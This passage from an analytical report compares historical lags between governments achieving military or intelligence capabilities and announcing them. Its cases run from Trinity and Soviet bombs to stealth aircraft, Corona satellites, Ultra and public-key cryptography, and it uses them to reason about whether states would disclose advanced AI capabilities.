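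Chessen and Martell's main argument for a peaceful, visible programme is about trust. Nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, they write, yet it lost public confidence, partly because people associated it with the bomb. AI from a secret military project could lose public confidence too, and people don't adopt technology they distrust. Chessen and Martell think adoption matters more than invention because they expect AGI to be useful in countless fields and reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" that wins simply by existing. They also credit Apollo with winning admiration abroad and attracting talent (Martell's mother took a mathematics degree on an Apollo-related scholarship). They add that a peaceful, visible programme might be less likely to provoke a militarised race with China.

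A government could agree with all this advice and still hide a particular discovery. Chessen and Martell themselves want to protect expensive models from theft and test them for threats to national security. They don't discuss what their open programme should do if its newest model can break into most of the world's networks. Someone who shares their outlook could reply that such abilities are a small part of AI's value, so the state can hide them without making the whole programme secret.

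The need to recruit researchers strengthens the case for openness. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. They treat this as a security problem, but a classified project would presumably exclude many of these researchers and might then have to choose between keeping its work secret and leading the field.

Funding is another reason to announce capabilities. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of a race for AGI turns its developers into strategic assets and justifies enormous investment, such as Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure project endorsed by President Trump. A company under state direction, and a minister who had backed it, would have the same reason to advertise. But impressive claims can attract money whether or not they are true, so we can expect many announcements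 without knowing whether the programme will disclose the capability that worries its own testers.

Some people believe that advanced AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) documents this view with Aschenbrenner's claim that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". A government developing such a weapon might hide its lead at first, because enemies who learned of it six months before it was finished would have six months to act. Once the weapon was ready for use, the government might announce it to deter them.

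### Governments as customers

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics accept his view of how fast AI will improve and how much armies will need it, but deny that a state takeover follows. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government built a Manhattan Project for it. Bombers need jet engines, and the state protects the bomber by controlling particular blueprints and the last few steps of production, while the underlying industry stays largely private and open. If AI is a similar input, a defence ministry can buy the same model as everyone else, combine it with classified data and plans, and keep only the result secret. The company would still announce the model, so the public would know its general capabilities but not what the ministry did with it.

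This works only if the model needs a lot of secret work before it becomes dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview doesn't fit this condition well, because it needed no such work to exploit unknown flaws. For cyber operations, at least, a purchased model may already have most of the dangerous capability.

The historical record doesn't show which pattern to expect. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* sorts 35 American innovations into overlapping classes and gives the share of each class that came from projects led by the federal government. That share is 78 per cent for megaprojects, 57 per cent for technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40 per cent for general-purpose technologies and 23 per cent for past advances in AI. Frontier AI arguably belongs to all four classes.

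### Delay, and what would end it

The case for a limited delay is clearest in cyber security. When a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's owners need time to repair them, and attackers will look for the same flaws as soon as they have a comparable model. A few months' head start for defenders could prevent a lot of damage. But this argument supports delaying access much more than delaying disclosure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but restricted access to it, and a hospital without access has more reason to hurry its repairs if it has heard about the model.

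Critics of delay say that a testing period has no natural end. The regulatory plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) shows how this could happen without any bad intent. In its last phase, regulators decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. If the tests don't show that the model is acceptably safe, regulators can ask for more tests, safeguards or training. That is sensible for safety, but it leaves open how many rounds there may be.

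A fully government-run project might have even less reason to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal checkpoints at which the project must make a positive case for safety before continuing. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to project leaders (including people in the executive branch), internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team. For emergencies, she suggests a version of CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Her design is meant to inform the people in charge, and it could do so without the public ever being told.

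An example with invented figures shows how much longer officials can delay an announcement once they find a use for the capability. Suppose they decide each month whether to announce it. While their reasons for waiting are purely technical, the chance that they wait another month is 70 per cent. The average delay is a little over three months, and the chance that they are still silent after a year is about 1 per cent. Then an intelligence agency starts using the capability and objects to publicity, and the monthly chance of waiting rises to 95 per cent. The average delay becomes 20 months, and the chance of silence after a year rises to 54 per cent. Officials follow the same procedure in both cases and can truthfully say throughout that the matter is under review.

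Supporters of delay can reply that the state should decide in advance when the delay ends. Kokotajlo's benchmark rule would do this, since a score would trigger publication whether or not anyone had finished testing. Requiring companies to report only to the government would not. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for companies to report capabilities to officials, and warns that without this a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before the government knew it existed. Such reports help the state act in time, but the state could also keep the reported capabilities secret.

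### Forecasts with numbers

The closest thing to a numerical forecast of the disclosure lag is on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. A user called uganda asks, "50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known ..." Around November 2024, the median of 60 forecasters was 1,207 hours (50 days), and they gave about a 17 per cent chance to a gap of more than 10,000 hours (nearly 14 months). By 30 October 2025, the median of 65 forecasters was 1,334 hours (about 56 days), according to the page of a related question, Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020). The middle half of that forecast ran from 11 days to almost eight months.

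The median is below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, though most of his range lies inside that middle half. The two aren't quite comparable, because he was describing frontier capabilities in general and expected the gap for AGI to be longer. The question also has serious weaknesses as evidence. Few people have answered it, it assumes that the public will find out, it counts a leak the same as an announcement, and nobody will learn who was right for half a century.

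The play-money market *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible* gave an 88 per cent chance that the system's existence and name would leak before the official announcement, according to a copy from November 2024. The market concerned only an AGI that everyone could eventually use, so it has little bearing on a military system.

Other forecasts concern who will build AGI. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus users gave an 11 per cent chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project, and 87 per cent that it would be part of a for-profit company. Their median date for a Manhattan- or Apollo-style AI project was 19 February 2028, about three months later than the median a year before. The median for their main AGI question was 8 November 2030. That question is when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" such a system, so an AGI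 kept secret would not resolve it.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a much higher figure for government involvement, from a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts. On average, they gave a 34 per cent chance that a project led by the federal government would build and acquire the first system to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that it appears in the United States by 2035. The uncertainty range was 11 to 61 per cent. If that happened, they thought there was a 46 per cent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project. Multiplying the two gives roughly a one in six chance of a military or intelligence project, the kind most likely to keep its capabilities secret. The workshop's questions did not cover whether the public would be told.

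One question does concern government announcements. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would publicly declare, by 31 July 2026, that AGI had been achieved within its country. The organisers told forecasters to consider political incentives. The declaration had to come from an official source and use the term "AGI", but experts did not have to agree that it was true. The answer could therefore be "yes" if a government falsely claimed AGI, or "no" if a government had AGI but kept it secret. None of these questions covers how likely a national programme is to announce a capability it has confirmed in its own tests.

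### Where the three predictions part

If Chinese intelligence already knows of a capability, or would learn of it anyway, the US government gains little by concealing it, and prompt announcement should be more attractive. Yet Kokotajlo thinks project leaders and the executive branch will exaggerate the downsides of telling people. Officials' beliefs about foreign spying matter more for predicting what they will do than how good the spying is.

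A company with customers has commercial reasons to announce new capabilities, so a low probability of a government project seems to favour early disclosure. But Kokotajlo's forecast could come true without a government project if a company preferred silence and the president had been told and agreed.

Supporters of the Apollo model and critics of a takeover also assume that AI is most valuable when many people use it. That could be true of AI for medicine and office work but not of a system that can disable an enemy's networks. If so, one programme might announce its medical and office capabilities within weeks and hide its ability to disable networks for years. Forecasts that treat "AGI" as a single capability can't describe that outcome.

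The prediction that governments will delay disclosure depends on what officials do with a capability during testing. A published end date or a fixed trigger for disclosure would be evidence that they intend to end their silence. If an agency is already using the capability in operations, testing does not explain the silence well. Some capabilities may also have no clear arrival date. The workshop's participants noted that a tenfold speed-up in research has no attention-grabbing moment of arrival, and a government can hardly be prompt in announcing a capability that its own experts have not yet agreed it has.

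## Nuclear weapons, aircraft and satellites

The first atomic bomb exploded at about 5:30 in the morning on 16 July 1945, in the New Mexico desert, and a forest ranger 150 miles away saw the flash. A capability that somebody has to explode, fly or launch usually has a clear date of first success, so its disclosure lag is easier to measure than that of an AI model. The test may also reveal the capability to outsiders.

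The table lists the main cases. If a rival or a newspaper revealed a capability before the state that owned it did, the table gives the earlier date.

| Capability | First success | First public statement | Who made it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | 16 July 1945 | 6 August 1945 | President Truman | 21 days |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 29 August 1949 | 23 September 1949 | President Truman | 25 days |
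| US hydrogen device | 1 November 1952 | 16 November 1952, in part | US Atomic Energy Commission | 15 days |
| Soviet thermonuclear bomb | 12 August 1953 | 8 August 1953 | Georgy Malenkov, Soviet premier | 4 days before the test |
| Soviet intercontinental missile | 21 August 1957 | 26 August 1957 | TASS, the Soviet news agency | 5 days |
| Sputnik satellite | 4 October 1957 | Same night | TASS | Hours |
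| US Corona spy satellites | August 1960 | February 1995 | President Clinton | 34 years |
| US A-12 spy plane | April 1962 | 29 February 1964, in part | President Johnson | 22 months |
| Chinese atomic bomb | 16 October 1964 | Same day | Chinese government | Hours |
| Israeli atomic bomb | Around 1967 | None | Nobody | About 59 years so far |
| South African atomic bomb | 1979 to 1982 | 24 March 1993 | President de Klerk | 11 to 13 years |
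| US F-117 stealth aircraft | 1981 | 10 November 1988 | US Defense Department | 7 years |
| Chinese anti-satellite weapon | 11 January 2007 | 17 January 2007 | An American magazine | 6 days |
| Chinese orbital hypersonic weapon | 27 July 2021 | 16 October 2021 | Financial Times, from unnamed sources | 81 days |

The South African figure is a range because the count can start from the first complete device or from the first one an aircraft could carry. The Israeli date is an estimate by historians.

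### The cover story for Trinity

Manhattan Project officials prepared cover stories well before the Trinity nuclear test in July 1945. William Laurence, a newspaper reporter working for the project, had drafted press releases by 14 May, according to *Trinity test press releases (May 1945)*. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, cared above all about secrecy. If radioactive dust forced the army to evacuate nearby families, officials planned to blame gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump.

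Nobody ordered an evacuation, but many people had seen the light or felt the blast. Groves described how he had handled the press in a memorandum to the Secretary of War two days later, reprinted as *The Test* (2015). Shortly before eleven on the morning of the test, stories from across the state began reaching the Associated Press office in Albuquerque. Groves had the commander of the local air base issue a release, and the wartime Office of Censorship helped him confine the papers to that text and a few short eyewitness accounts. The release, which the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Trinity* quotes, said that a remote ammunition magazine had exploded without killing or injuring anyone. The Clovis News-Journal printed this, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists had designed the bomb.

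The story had to last only three weeks, until 6 August, when an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The White House announced what the weapon was and said it had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT. The War Department (1945) issued an account of the New Mexico test that put the cost of the whole effort at $2 billion. On 12 August the government also published a long technical history by the physicist Henry Smyth, which described in general terms how the project had produced its explosive material but left out the design of the bomb.

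The lag is only twenty-one days if it is measured from the Trinity test. Project scientists achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. If that reaction counts as the first evidence that a bomb was possible, the lag is two years and eight months.

### Congress and the spies

Most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. The project's leaders began to brief a handful of senior members only in February 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed in 1943 not to investigate the project's plants, at the Secretary of War's request. He got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

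By then Soviet intelligence had been collecting reports on British and American bomb work for more than three years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 and told him that a test was near. It took place as the Allied leaders were meeting at Potsdam (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). Truman mentioned to Stalin at the conference on 24 July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little interest, presumably because he already knew.

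The secrecy worked much better against American legislators than against the Soviet Union, the rival it mattered most to deceive. But his spies' reports had not led Stalin to give the bomb nearly the priority it had in America. He ordered an all-out effort on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. His scientists already had much of the method by then, and the destruction of a city seems to have changed his mind. That fits Montgomery's argument that other governments may discount a military capability until somebody demonstrates it.

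### Silence in the journals and dust in the air

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked out, without help from spies, that the United States had a bomb project. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, although it had been the most exciting subject in their field two years before. He inferred that they had gone to work on a weapon, and that spring he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

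American physicists had agreed among themselves to hold back such papers, and the resulting gap revealed that they had a secret. Flerov could infer this only because he had known the field when its research was still published. A project in a field that had never been public would have left no such gap. It is hard to know how much his letter achieved, because Soviet officials also had intelligence reports on the subject when they restarted uranium research in September 1942.

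Americans learned of the Soviet bomb from radioactive dust carried by the wind. A nuclear explosion creates radioactive atoms that do not occur in nature and can travel thousands of miles. Some kinds decay within days and others last for months, so chemists can tell from the proportions in a sample roughly when the explosion took place. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane carried filter papers on a flight from Japan to Alaska. One of them gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alarm level of 50. The monitoring system's 111 previous alarms had all had natural causes. This time, other aircraft followed the cloud, and navy scientists found fission products in rainwater. The chemists dated the explosion to the end of August.

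A panel of senior scientists agreed with them on 19 September. A CIA report dated the following day still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. In his announcement on 23 September, Truman deliberately referred to an atomic "explosion" rather than a bomb.

In reply, TASS suggested on 25 September that foreigners might have noticed blasting for large construction projects. It added that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947, as its foreign minister had claimed at the time. The Soviet government had therefore claimed to have the bomb two years before it did, and then would not confirm its first test. Stalin publicly confirmed that his country had tested a bomb only in October 1951, just over two years after that test, when the White House had already announced another Soviet explosion. He may have kept quiet because he feared an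 American attack while he still had very few bombs, but nobody has found a document that settles the question.

### Hydrogen bombs and same-day announcements

The United States disclosed its hydrogen device in stages. It exploded the device on a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election. The explosion released roughly 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb and destroyed an island. Some of the thousands of servicemen present described it in letters home, which newspapers printed. On 16 November the Atomic Energy Commission said only that its latest tests had included experiments contributing to research on thermonuclear weapons. The government did not say plainly that it had exploded a full-scale thermonuclear device until February 1954. The delay was therefore 15 days if the first statement counts as disclosure, and 15 months if it does not.

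On 8 August 1953, four days before Soviet scientists tested their hydrogen bomb, Malenkov told the Supreme Soviet that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the weapon. If the test had failed, he would have claimed a bomb the Soviet Union did not have. The Soviet press reported the test on 20 August.

From 1960 onwards, new nuclear states usually announced their first test on the day it took place, as France did in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Several countries ran detection networks in this period, so silence would have gained the new nuclear states little. China's test was hardly a surprise, because Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, had said publicly on 29 September 1964 that one might come soon. The Chinese government's statement promised never to use nuclear weapons first and presented the bomb as a defence against American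 threats, but gave no technical details. American analysts, most of whom had expected plutonium, learned from the debris that the bomb used enriched uranium.

### Bombs that nobody tested in public

Two states avoided the problem of visible tests by carrying out none that they admitted. Israel disclosed its reactor at Dimona in December 1960, after American officials and journalists had begun asking about it, and said its purpose was peaceful. Historians believe that Israel had assembled its first usable devices by the June 1967 war. Successive governments have said that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and they have kept to that wording even after Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986. Open Nuclear Network's *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (2026)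 still lists Israel among "known or alleged nuclear-armed states".

A secret weapon usually has little deterrent value, but Israel can deter its enemies without confirming that it has nuclear weapons because almost everyone believes it does. Among other benefits, its silence spares the United States an open quarrel with an ally over proliferation. A leak and decades of foreign estimates have ended the secret in practice, but Israel has not disclosed its weapons in the sense of making a deliberate public statement.

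South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was nearly exposed in 1977, when a Soviet satellite found shafts for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Foreign governments pressed South Africa to abandon the site, but its engineers still finished their bombs, using the "gun" design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. That design hardly needs a full test. According to the National Security Archive, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, saw no reason to test the gun-type bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, because his staff had already tested its components. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them. By then publicity could no longer endanger the weapons, and inspectors were trying to account for the country's uranium.

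*Seeking the Bomb*, by the political scientist Vipin Narang, compares how states have pursued nuclear weapons. MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* reports his finding that at least 29 countries made some effort, 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded. "Sprinters", such as the United States and China, were strong enough to build the bomb on their own timetables. States in "sheltered pursuit" had a great power that tolerated their work, and "hiders" tried to finish before anyone could stop them. Switzer's review, *Seeking The Bomb* (2024), reports that ten states hid their programmes and only South Africa got a bomb that way.

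| Strategy | Tried to build a bomb | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | 3 | 3 |
| Hiding | 10 | 1 |

About 53 per cent of the states that tried to build a nuclear bomb hid the attempt, and nine out of ten of those failed. According to Narang, Syria may have been within weeks of finishing a reactor when Israeli aircraft bombed it in 2007. Narang thinks South Africa succeeded in secret partly because American intelligence had poor coverage of the southern hemisphere.

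States hid when they had powerful enemies and no protector, and they might have failed faster in the open, so their failures do not prove that hiding is a bad policy. The table may also omit hiders that gave up before anybody noticed. Narang's "hiding" label does not cover every secret programme. The American and Soviet "sprints" were secret for years, but they count as sprints because nobody could have stopped them. Switzer adds that the theory behind the categories is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a testable model. He points out that it starts with states that have already decided to build the bomb, usually because of hostile neighbours, and then sorts them by whether they face a serious threat. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, is more impressed and highlights Narang's prediction that many future programmes will be hidden, because most of the remaining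 candidates are vulnerable to outside pressure.

### Spy planes and stealth

A secret aircraft is hard to hide because people can see it in flight. The US government publicly described the U-2 spy plane as a weather research aircraft during its first years. Soviet radar tracked the plane from its earliest flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956, but the Soviet government could not shoot it down and said little about it in public. The American public learned the truth in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot one down. The US government repeated the weather story, and a few days later Khrushchev revealed that the pilot had been captured alive.

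Its successor, the CIA's A-12, first flew in April 1962 and could fly at more than three times the speed of sound. By early 1964 there were several related aircraft, and officials doubted that they could keep them all hidden. President Johnson announced on 29 February 1964 that the United States had an experimental jet called the A-11, capable of more than 2,000 miles an hour. The Air Force showed the press a fighter version. The A-12 itself stayed secret until long after the CIA retired it in 1968. In July 1964 Johnson announced another related aircraft, the SR-71, five months before its first flight.

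Mahnken's framework covers partial announcements like Johnson's. He describes three ways of handling information about a weapons programme. A "standard" programme is public from the start, with regular reports on cost and performance. In a "classified" programme, the government hides the weapon or its main features to delay the adversary's response. In "selective disclosure", the government reveals something to provoke a response, preferably one that wastes the adversary's money. For each programme, Mahnken records when the government approved the weapon, unveiled it, deployed it and first used it in combat, and when an adversary learned in detail what it could do. Four American aircraft show how much the timing of these events can vary.

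| Aircraft | Unveiled | First flight | In service | First combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-1B bomber | At the start, in 1981 | 1984 | 1986 | 1998 |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | November 1988 | 1981 | 1983 | 1989 |
| B-2 stealth bomber | November 1988 | July 1989 | 1997 | 1999 |
| Tacit Blue stealth test aircraft | 1996 | 1982 | Never | Never |

The United States developed the B-1B openly because American planners wanted Soviet leaders to keep spending heavily on air defence, which had long taken about 15 per cent of the Soviet military budget. A bomber that Soviet leaders knew was coming, and that could fly very low, gave them a reason to buy new radars and interceptors.

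Stealth, the design of aircraft that radar can hardly detect, began as an open research topic and then became secret. Aviation Week reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying companies to study it. In 1977, test aircraft flew against radars, including Soviet models. On 22 August 1980, during an election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". Mahnken says the news shocked the programme's managers. Brown was partly answering critics of the Carter administration, which had cancelled the original B-1 bomber. The F-117 would also soon need budgets too large to hide.

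The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983 at a new $200 million base in the Nevada desert. The Pentagon unveiled it on 10 November 1988, just after an election, because the Reagan administration had accused its predecessor of playing politics with stealth before one. In the meantime, the Soviets could read a good deal about stealth in the American press, and in 1986 a toy company sold a plastic kit of a stealth fighter, though it looked very little like the real one. A 1985 US intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviets knew of American plans for stealth but that their air defences would stay vulnerable for at least ten years. By then the existence of stealth was publicly known, and the Pentagon was protecting the aircraft's shape, its materials and the fact that a squadron was ready for war.

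Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the price of the B-2. The Air Force nearly used the F-117 against Libya in 1986, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal it. Under Axelrod's model, waiting is the better choice when the stakes are modest and better occasions may come. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased spending on air defence by 8 per cent a year, so the United States got some of the benefit of disclosure without officially disclosing the aircraft.

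### Disclosures of things that did not work

Mahnken also describes cases in which a government advertised a capability it did not have. In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its few new bombers over Moscow in a way that made the fleet look much larger. In June 1984 an American missile defence interceptor destroyed a target missile after three failures. The test's directors had planned to blow up the target on the earlier attempts if the interceptor came close, but it never did. The Pentagon dropped that plan for the fourth attempt, partly because discovery would have cast doubt on real American technology. The directors instead illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that leaders in Moscow had seen American missile defence as a real threat, although it is hard to say how much this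 test contributed.

An announcement is weak evidence that a capability exists. Observers can also wrongly take a state's silence to mean that it lacks a capability. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed its leaders, but kept it secret for years, during which it could not deter anyone.

In a 2021 article, Mahnken advises governments to ask five questions when choosing what to reveal: how much the competitor cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly it could find a counter, how much that counter would cost, and how soon the government itself could take the next step. This list adds cost and bureaucracy to the two conditions in Green and Long's theory. However, Mahnken's own cases suggest that governments often do not follow any such procedure. He writes that managers who need funding want to show off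 a programme, security officers want to hide it, and standing classification rules frequently determine the outcome before a minister has considered the matter. The American electoral calendar also helped determine when both of the big disclosures about stealth were made.

### Satellites, and a rocket to the Moon

The Soviet government announced Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the night of its launch. The satellite transmitted on radio frequencies that amateurs anywhere could pick up, so doubters could check the claim. Six weeks earlier, TASS had taken five days to announce the first successful flight of the missile on which the launcher was based, and many Americans had not believed the announcement. Even after Sputnik, the government kept the name of the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, secret from the Soviet public until he died in 1966.

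The United States disguised Corona, its first spy satellite programme, as a public one. The Air Force called the satellites Discoverer and said they carried scientific experiments. In August 1960 President Eisenhower showed reporters a Discoverer capsule, the first ever recovered from orbit. A second capsule, recovered a week later, contained photographs of the Soviet Union, which the government kept secret. President Carter acknowledged in 1978 that the United States used photographic satellites. President Clinton declassified Corona and more than 800,000 of its images in February 1995, nearly 23 years after its last flight.

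Soviet leaders soon recognised the American satellites' real purpose, and they launched spy satellites of their own under a similar scientific label. In the arms control agreements of 1972, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that let them rely on the satellites without mentioning them. Some of the secrecy protected details such as how sharp the pictures were. But much of it kept the public from learning what both governments already knew, to avoid a public argument over whether a state may photograph other countries from space.

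The Soviet programme to land a man on the Moon was also kept secret mainly from the public. Soviet leaders approved it in August 1964. Its giant rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. American satellites had photographed the N1 on its pad, so US intelligence knew roughly what was happening. After the Apollo landings, Soviet officials denied that they had ever been in a race, and they maintained this until 1989, when a Soviet newspaper published an account of the programme. The case has no disclosure lag in the strict sense, because the rocket never worked. However, a state may hide its failures for twenty years even if it reports its successes within hours, so its public announcements will make it look more capable than it was.

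### China's tests in space

According to Mahnken, the Chinese military concealed new weapons for years to avoid provoking a joint response from other countries, then began to display them. It paraded two new missiles in 2015, one designed to hit ships. In October 2019 it showed the DF-17, which carries a hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

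China did not announce its test of 11 January 2007, in which a missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite. The test left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit, where other countries could track them. An American magazine reported the test on 17 January, the White House confirmed it the next day, and the Chinese foreign ministry acknowledged it on 23 January, 12 days after the test.

In July 2021 China sent a hypersonic glide vehicle around the world on a rocket, according to American officials. The Financial Times first reported this on 16 October. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that the launch had been a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. On 27 October General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, confirmed that China had tested a hypersonic weapon. The American government had evidently known for about three months without telling the public, and it might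 have stayed silent if nobody had spoken to a newspaper.

### Do states announce what others can see?

The cases can test the simple rule that states announce capabilities others can see and conceal the rest. Trinity is hard to place because no rival had the instruments to detect it in 1945. In eight of the other rows of the first table, foreign governments had a good chance of detecting the event and working out what it was, and somebody told the public within 81 days. In the remaining five (Corona, the A-12, the F-117 and the bombs of Israel and South Africa), outsiders could not see the capability or could not be sure what they were looking at, and nobody told the public for at least 22 months.

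The rule is less accurate about what the owners chose to do. The Soviet Union in 1949 and China in 2007 and 2021 carried out tests that others could detect, and all three times others broke the news. The Soviet leaders may not have known that American aircraft were sampling the air, but China can hardly have expected to hide the cloud of debris from its 2007 test. The public learned of these tests sooner mainly because foreign observers disclosed what they had detected, which observers do not always do. Soviet leaders said little about the U-2 because its flights exposed the weakness of their air defences. American officials kept most of what they knew about the N1 secret, partly to avoid revealing how well their satellites could see.

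In other exceptions, governments announced something they could have kept hidden for longer. Brown's statement on stealth is one example, and the SR-71 and the B-2 were public before they had flown. In 2014 the United States declassified a set of satellites that watch other satellites, partly to deter attacks on its own. President Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons in March 2018, with computer animations, but Russia did not declare one of them, the Avangard glide vehicle, operational until December 2019. Elections, budgets and deterrence explain most of these announcements better than fear of being found out.

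Governments also have some choice over how visible their weapons are. South Africa used a design that it did not need to test, and the Air Force flew the F-117 at night from a remote base. Governments that had already decided on secrecy made their weapons harder to see, so the long lags in the five hidden cases are partly the effect of that decision. Developers test AI models on computers inside their own buildings, so AI resembles the South African bomb more than Trinity, although outsiders may have other ways of detecting an AI programme.

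Much of the secrecy in these cases came before there was a working system to disclose. The Manhattan Project ran in secret for about three years, and its leaders then hid the working bomb for three weeks. They had concealed the development because Germany might have been racing them, but that reason no longer applied once they had a bomb whose use would reveal it anyway. By contrast, officials announced the technology behind the F-117 in 1980, then hid the finished aircraft for five years after it entered service, to protect it until a war. South Africa hid both the development of its nuclear weapons and the finished weapons because it feared that other countries would stop the programme and punish it for having them. The Pentagon disclosed both the development of the B-1B and the finished aircraft.

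A state's reasons for concealing a weapon's development may not apply after a successful test, so prolonged secrecy during development is a poor guide to whether the state will announce the result. The four states that kept quiet about their first bomb for any length of time all developed it in secret, but so did China, which announced its successful test the same day.

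## Codebreaking and software exploits

Breaking a cipher or finding a software flaw produces only knowledge or a short piece of code, with no flash or debris for satellites or other sensors to detect. These secrets are therefore the closest precedents for an AI capability. Several governments and companies have kept them for decades, often long after others had made the same discovery.

### Ultra and Colossus

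During the Second World War, German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another and changed the substitution at every keystroke. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, began to read wartime Enigma messages in January 1940. They called this intelligence Ultra. The German high command used a different machine, Lorenz, which used wheels to generate a stream of apparently random letters and added them to each message. To attack it, the engineer Tommy Flowers built Colossus, which arrived at Bletchley in January 1944 and was perhaps the first electronic digital computer. Colossus tried possible wheel settings one by one, removed the letters each would have added, and counted how often the result showed patterns typical of German. A count well above chance meant the setting was probably right.

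Aldrich's *Policing the Past* (2004) recounts that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee told the Chiefs of Staff on 31 July 1945 that the existence of intelligence from codebreaking must "NEVER be disclosed". The committee gave two reasons in a 1948 paper, quoted in Thin Pinstriped Line's *Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025). First, future enemies who learned of the success would make sure Britain could not repeat it. Second, the committee wanted to deny the Germans and Japanese any excuse for their defeat, a reason that would still apply after every cipher of the period was obsolete.

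Officials doubted that the secret would last even a few years. They feared that historians comparing German and British records would notice that Allied commanders had reacted faster than any spy's report could explain. According to Aldrich, they therefore let official historians into the secret, had them sign a document about hiding it, and screened the memoirs of ministers and generals. In 1960 GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sampled nine of 516 Churchill files in the Cabinet Office and found three secret wartime papers. A full search removed 55 documents. Three years later, GCHQ discovered that archivists without clearance had seen and photographed more such papers elsewhere.

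Moscow knew about the codebreaking despite the secrecy. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, had worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypted messages to his handlers. The Soviet Union therefore knew more about the work than the public did, as it had with the atomic bomb.

The French intelligence officer Gustave Bertrand published a book on Enigma in 1973, but few people noticed. The British government relaxed its ban in the spring of 1974, according to *Ultra revelations*, and Frederick Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* appeared that year. The historian John Campbell writes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that the book took the public and professional historians completely by surprise.

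Colossus stayed secret for longer. Silicon UK's *GCHQ Releases Unseen Photos Of WW2 Colossus Computer* reports that eight of the ten machines were destroyed after the war, while GCHQ kept using the technology until the early 1960s. The government released some photographs in 1975, but the details stayed secret until 2000, as The Record notes. Britain's lead in electronic computing had ended long before then. In February 1946, about two years after Colossus reached Bletchley, the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a more general machine.

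### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Distributing keys was difficult for the armed forces, and James Ellis of GCHQ looked for a way to avoid it. Ellis says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that his idea came from a wartime Bell Telephone report. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line so that an eavesdropper could not make out the speech. Only the recipient knew the noise, and so could subtract it. Ellis saw that a recipient who took part in the encryption would not need to share a key with the sender. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build.

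His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and openly sends their product, *N*. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. Someone who knows the primes can easily reverse this, but working them out from their product is very slow.

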